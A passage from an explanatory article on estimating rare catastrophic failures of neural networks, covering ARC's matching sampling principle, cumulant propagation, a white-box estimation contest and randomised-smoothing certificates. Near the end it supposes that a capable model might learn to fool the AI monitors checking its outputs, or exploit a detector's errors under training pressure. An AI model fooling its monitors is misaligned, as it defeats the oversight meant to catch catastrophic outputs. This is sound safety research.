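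When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the staged method beat the pairing method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the pairing method could do better because its estimates tend to be too high. A developer checking for catastrophes might prefer that bias.

Importance sampling has a more basic limit, because it must find inputs that cause the failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen output, but if the outputs behave as though they were random, each has a probability of about 2^-256.

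### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture is that an algorithm that understands a network's structure never has to do worse than sampling. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* calls this the matching sampling principle. For every architecture, there should be an estimation algorithm, and for every setting of the weights, there should be an explanation no longer than a constant times the length of the weights. Given the explanation and the computing time for N runs of the network, the algorithm should estimate the network's average output with a squared error of at most

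(variance of the output) / N,

which is the expected squared error from averaging N random samples. The full statement requires this accuracy on average over many questions about the network, since otherwise the explanation could just contain the answer.

The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC hasn't formally defined. Roughly, it must not assume that inputs it hasn't checked behave like those it has. Suppose the explanation suggests an average output of zero, and the algorithm then finds an output of 1 on each of 100 inputs. If there are 2^n possible inputs, its estimate should be 100/2^n, whereas sampling would give 1. This rule is meant to guard against models like the one in the 2032 example, whose behaviour on tested inputs is misleading.

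Reading the weights might take far fewer samples than testing if it reveals the structure behind a failure. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. An algorithm given this structure can estimate each probability separately, using about three million samples in total, and multiply the results to get 10^-18. Direct sampling would take about 10^18 samples. The explanation of the network's structure could be as large as the network and incomprehensible to people, as long as the algorithm can use it.

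### Random networks and trained ones

ARC has made the most progress with untrained networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied fully connected networks with random weights and inputs drawn from a bell curve. Their method, cumulant propagation, starts with the means and covariances of the inputs and uses the weights to calculate the corresponding statistics for each layer in turn, without running the network on any input. It also calculates some higher-order statistics that measure departures from a bell curve.

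For a fixed number of layers and a strict enough accuracy target, they prove that the method needs about 1/n as much computation as sampling, where n is the number of units in each layer. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but they also tested ReLU networks with 256 units per layer. With two hidden layers, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling, and with four, about 10 to 100 times. With eight, the versions that tracked the most statistics did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The method often takes longer to run than sampling, because ARC hasn't optimised the code.

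The advantage was greater for rare events. The method had a typical error of under 30% for probabilities near one in 570,000, using about as much computation as 5,695 runs of a four-layer network. Sampling with the same amount of computation would almost always find no cases and give an estimate of zero.

A 2026 contest run by ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd shows how much depth matters. Contestants received the weights of random networks and had to estimate each unit's average output. The first phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 units, and the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. For the second phase, which closed in October, the organisers switched to 16 layers of 1,024 units to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive.

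Estimation is even harder for trained networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that with random weights, the distribution of signals stays close to a bell curve, so a few statistics describe it well. Training can make particular higher-order statistics important, and the algorithm would need information about which ones to track. ARC hopes to build up this information during training, with a small update after each step.

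Researchers may be unable to work out a finished network's structure from its weights. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that someone reading its code learns only what they could learn by running it. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives this as a reason to watch the training process instead of analysing only the final weights.

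The same post lists the parts the plan still needs. Estimators for many kinds of network are the most advanced. ARC needs tools that turn structure found during training into advice, but it doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. It has spent very little time on real-world inputs, which have no simple formula. It also needs a mathematical definition of the behaviour to reward, which the post's author considers the most neglected part of the agenda. An optional fifth part would detect outputs that look good for the wrong reasons, but the author can't say how it would work.

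### Certificates for a whole neighbourhood

Even a very low estimated failure rate does not rule out failures. A certificate guarantees that the answer stays the same within a stated distance of one input, which is the kind of stability that robust error measures. Randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter analysed in 2019, can provide certificates for almost any image classifier.

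The method adds bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the image, runs the classifier on many noisy copies, and returns the most common answer. Suppose the classifier answers "cat" on a share p of noisy copies, with p above one half. If an attacker moves the image by a distance r, the cloud of noisy copies moves by r too. The share of "cat" answers falls fastest if the classifier's boundary is a flat plane at right angles to the move, and even then it is still

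Φ(Φ^(−1)(p) − r/σ),

where Φ^(−1)(p) is the number of standard deviations that a bell-curve variable stays below with probability p. This share remains above one half as long as r is smaller than

R = σ · Φ^(−1)(p).

For p = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, R is about 1.16, so the smoothed classifier gives the same answer at every point within that distance, including points nobody has tested.

Developers have to estimate p from a finite number of noisy copies. If the network labels all of 100,000 copies "cat", the reasoning behind the rule of three gives 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. Doubling the radius at the same noise level would take about 5 × 10^14 copies. These numbers don't depend on the input dimension.

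The dimension matters when an attacker may change every number in the image. Changing each of d numbers by t moves the image by t√d, so the certificate covers such changes only if t is below R/√d. With R = 1.16, this limit is about five brightness levels out of 255 for a CIFAR-10 image, but less than one level for an ImageNet image with 150,528 numbers. More noise increases the radius but hides the picture. Large images tolerate more noise because neighbouring pixels are similar, which partly makes up for their lower limit. Aounon Kumar and colleagues proved in 2020 that many other noise distributions have a similar problem with dimension.

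Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier gave the correct answer with a certified radius of 0.5 on 49% of test images. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over all the colour values, shifts each one by about a third of a brightness level.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

A certificate can replace labels for the points in a ball around an image, but only if those points should all have the same label as the image. If the smoothed classifier classifies an image of a dog as a cat, the certificate guarantees that it will make the same mistake throughout the ball.

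Tests require someone to judge each output. Forecasts reduce the number of tests, and estimates from the weights might one day make most of them unnecessary, but both still need a rule for recognising bad outputs. Jones and colleagues could detect outputs about chlorine gas by looking for the word "bleach". ARC suggests that a team of AI models could check each output for signs of catastrophe, and developers could then train the main model to lower the estimated probability of catastrophe. ARC acknowledges that a more capable model might learn to fool the models checking it.

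If the catastrophe detector was trained on labelled examples, the lower bounds on uniform error can apply to it too. A low average error wouldn't be enough, because training the main model against the detector could favour outputs that the detector wrongly accepts.

Even a perfect reading of the weights shows only what the network does. If a network trained on wrong codes for the 30-bit lock outputs zero on every input, someone reading its weights can prove that it never opens the lock but can't learn from them which code should have opened it.
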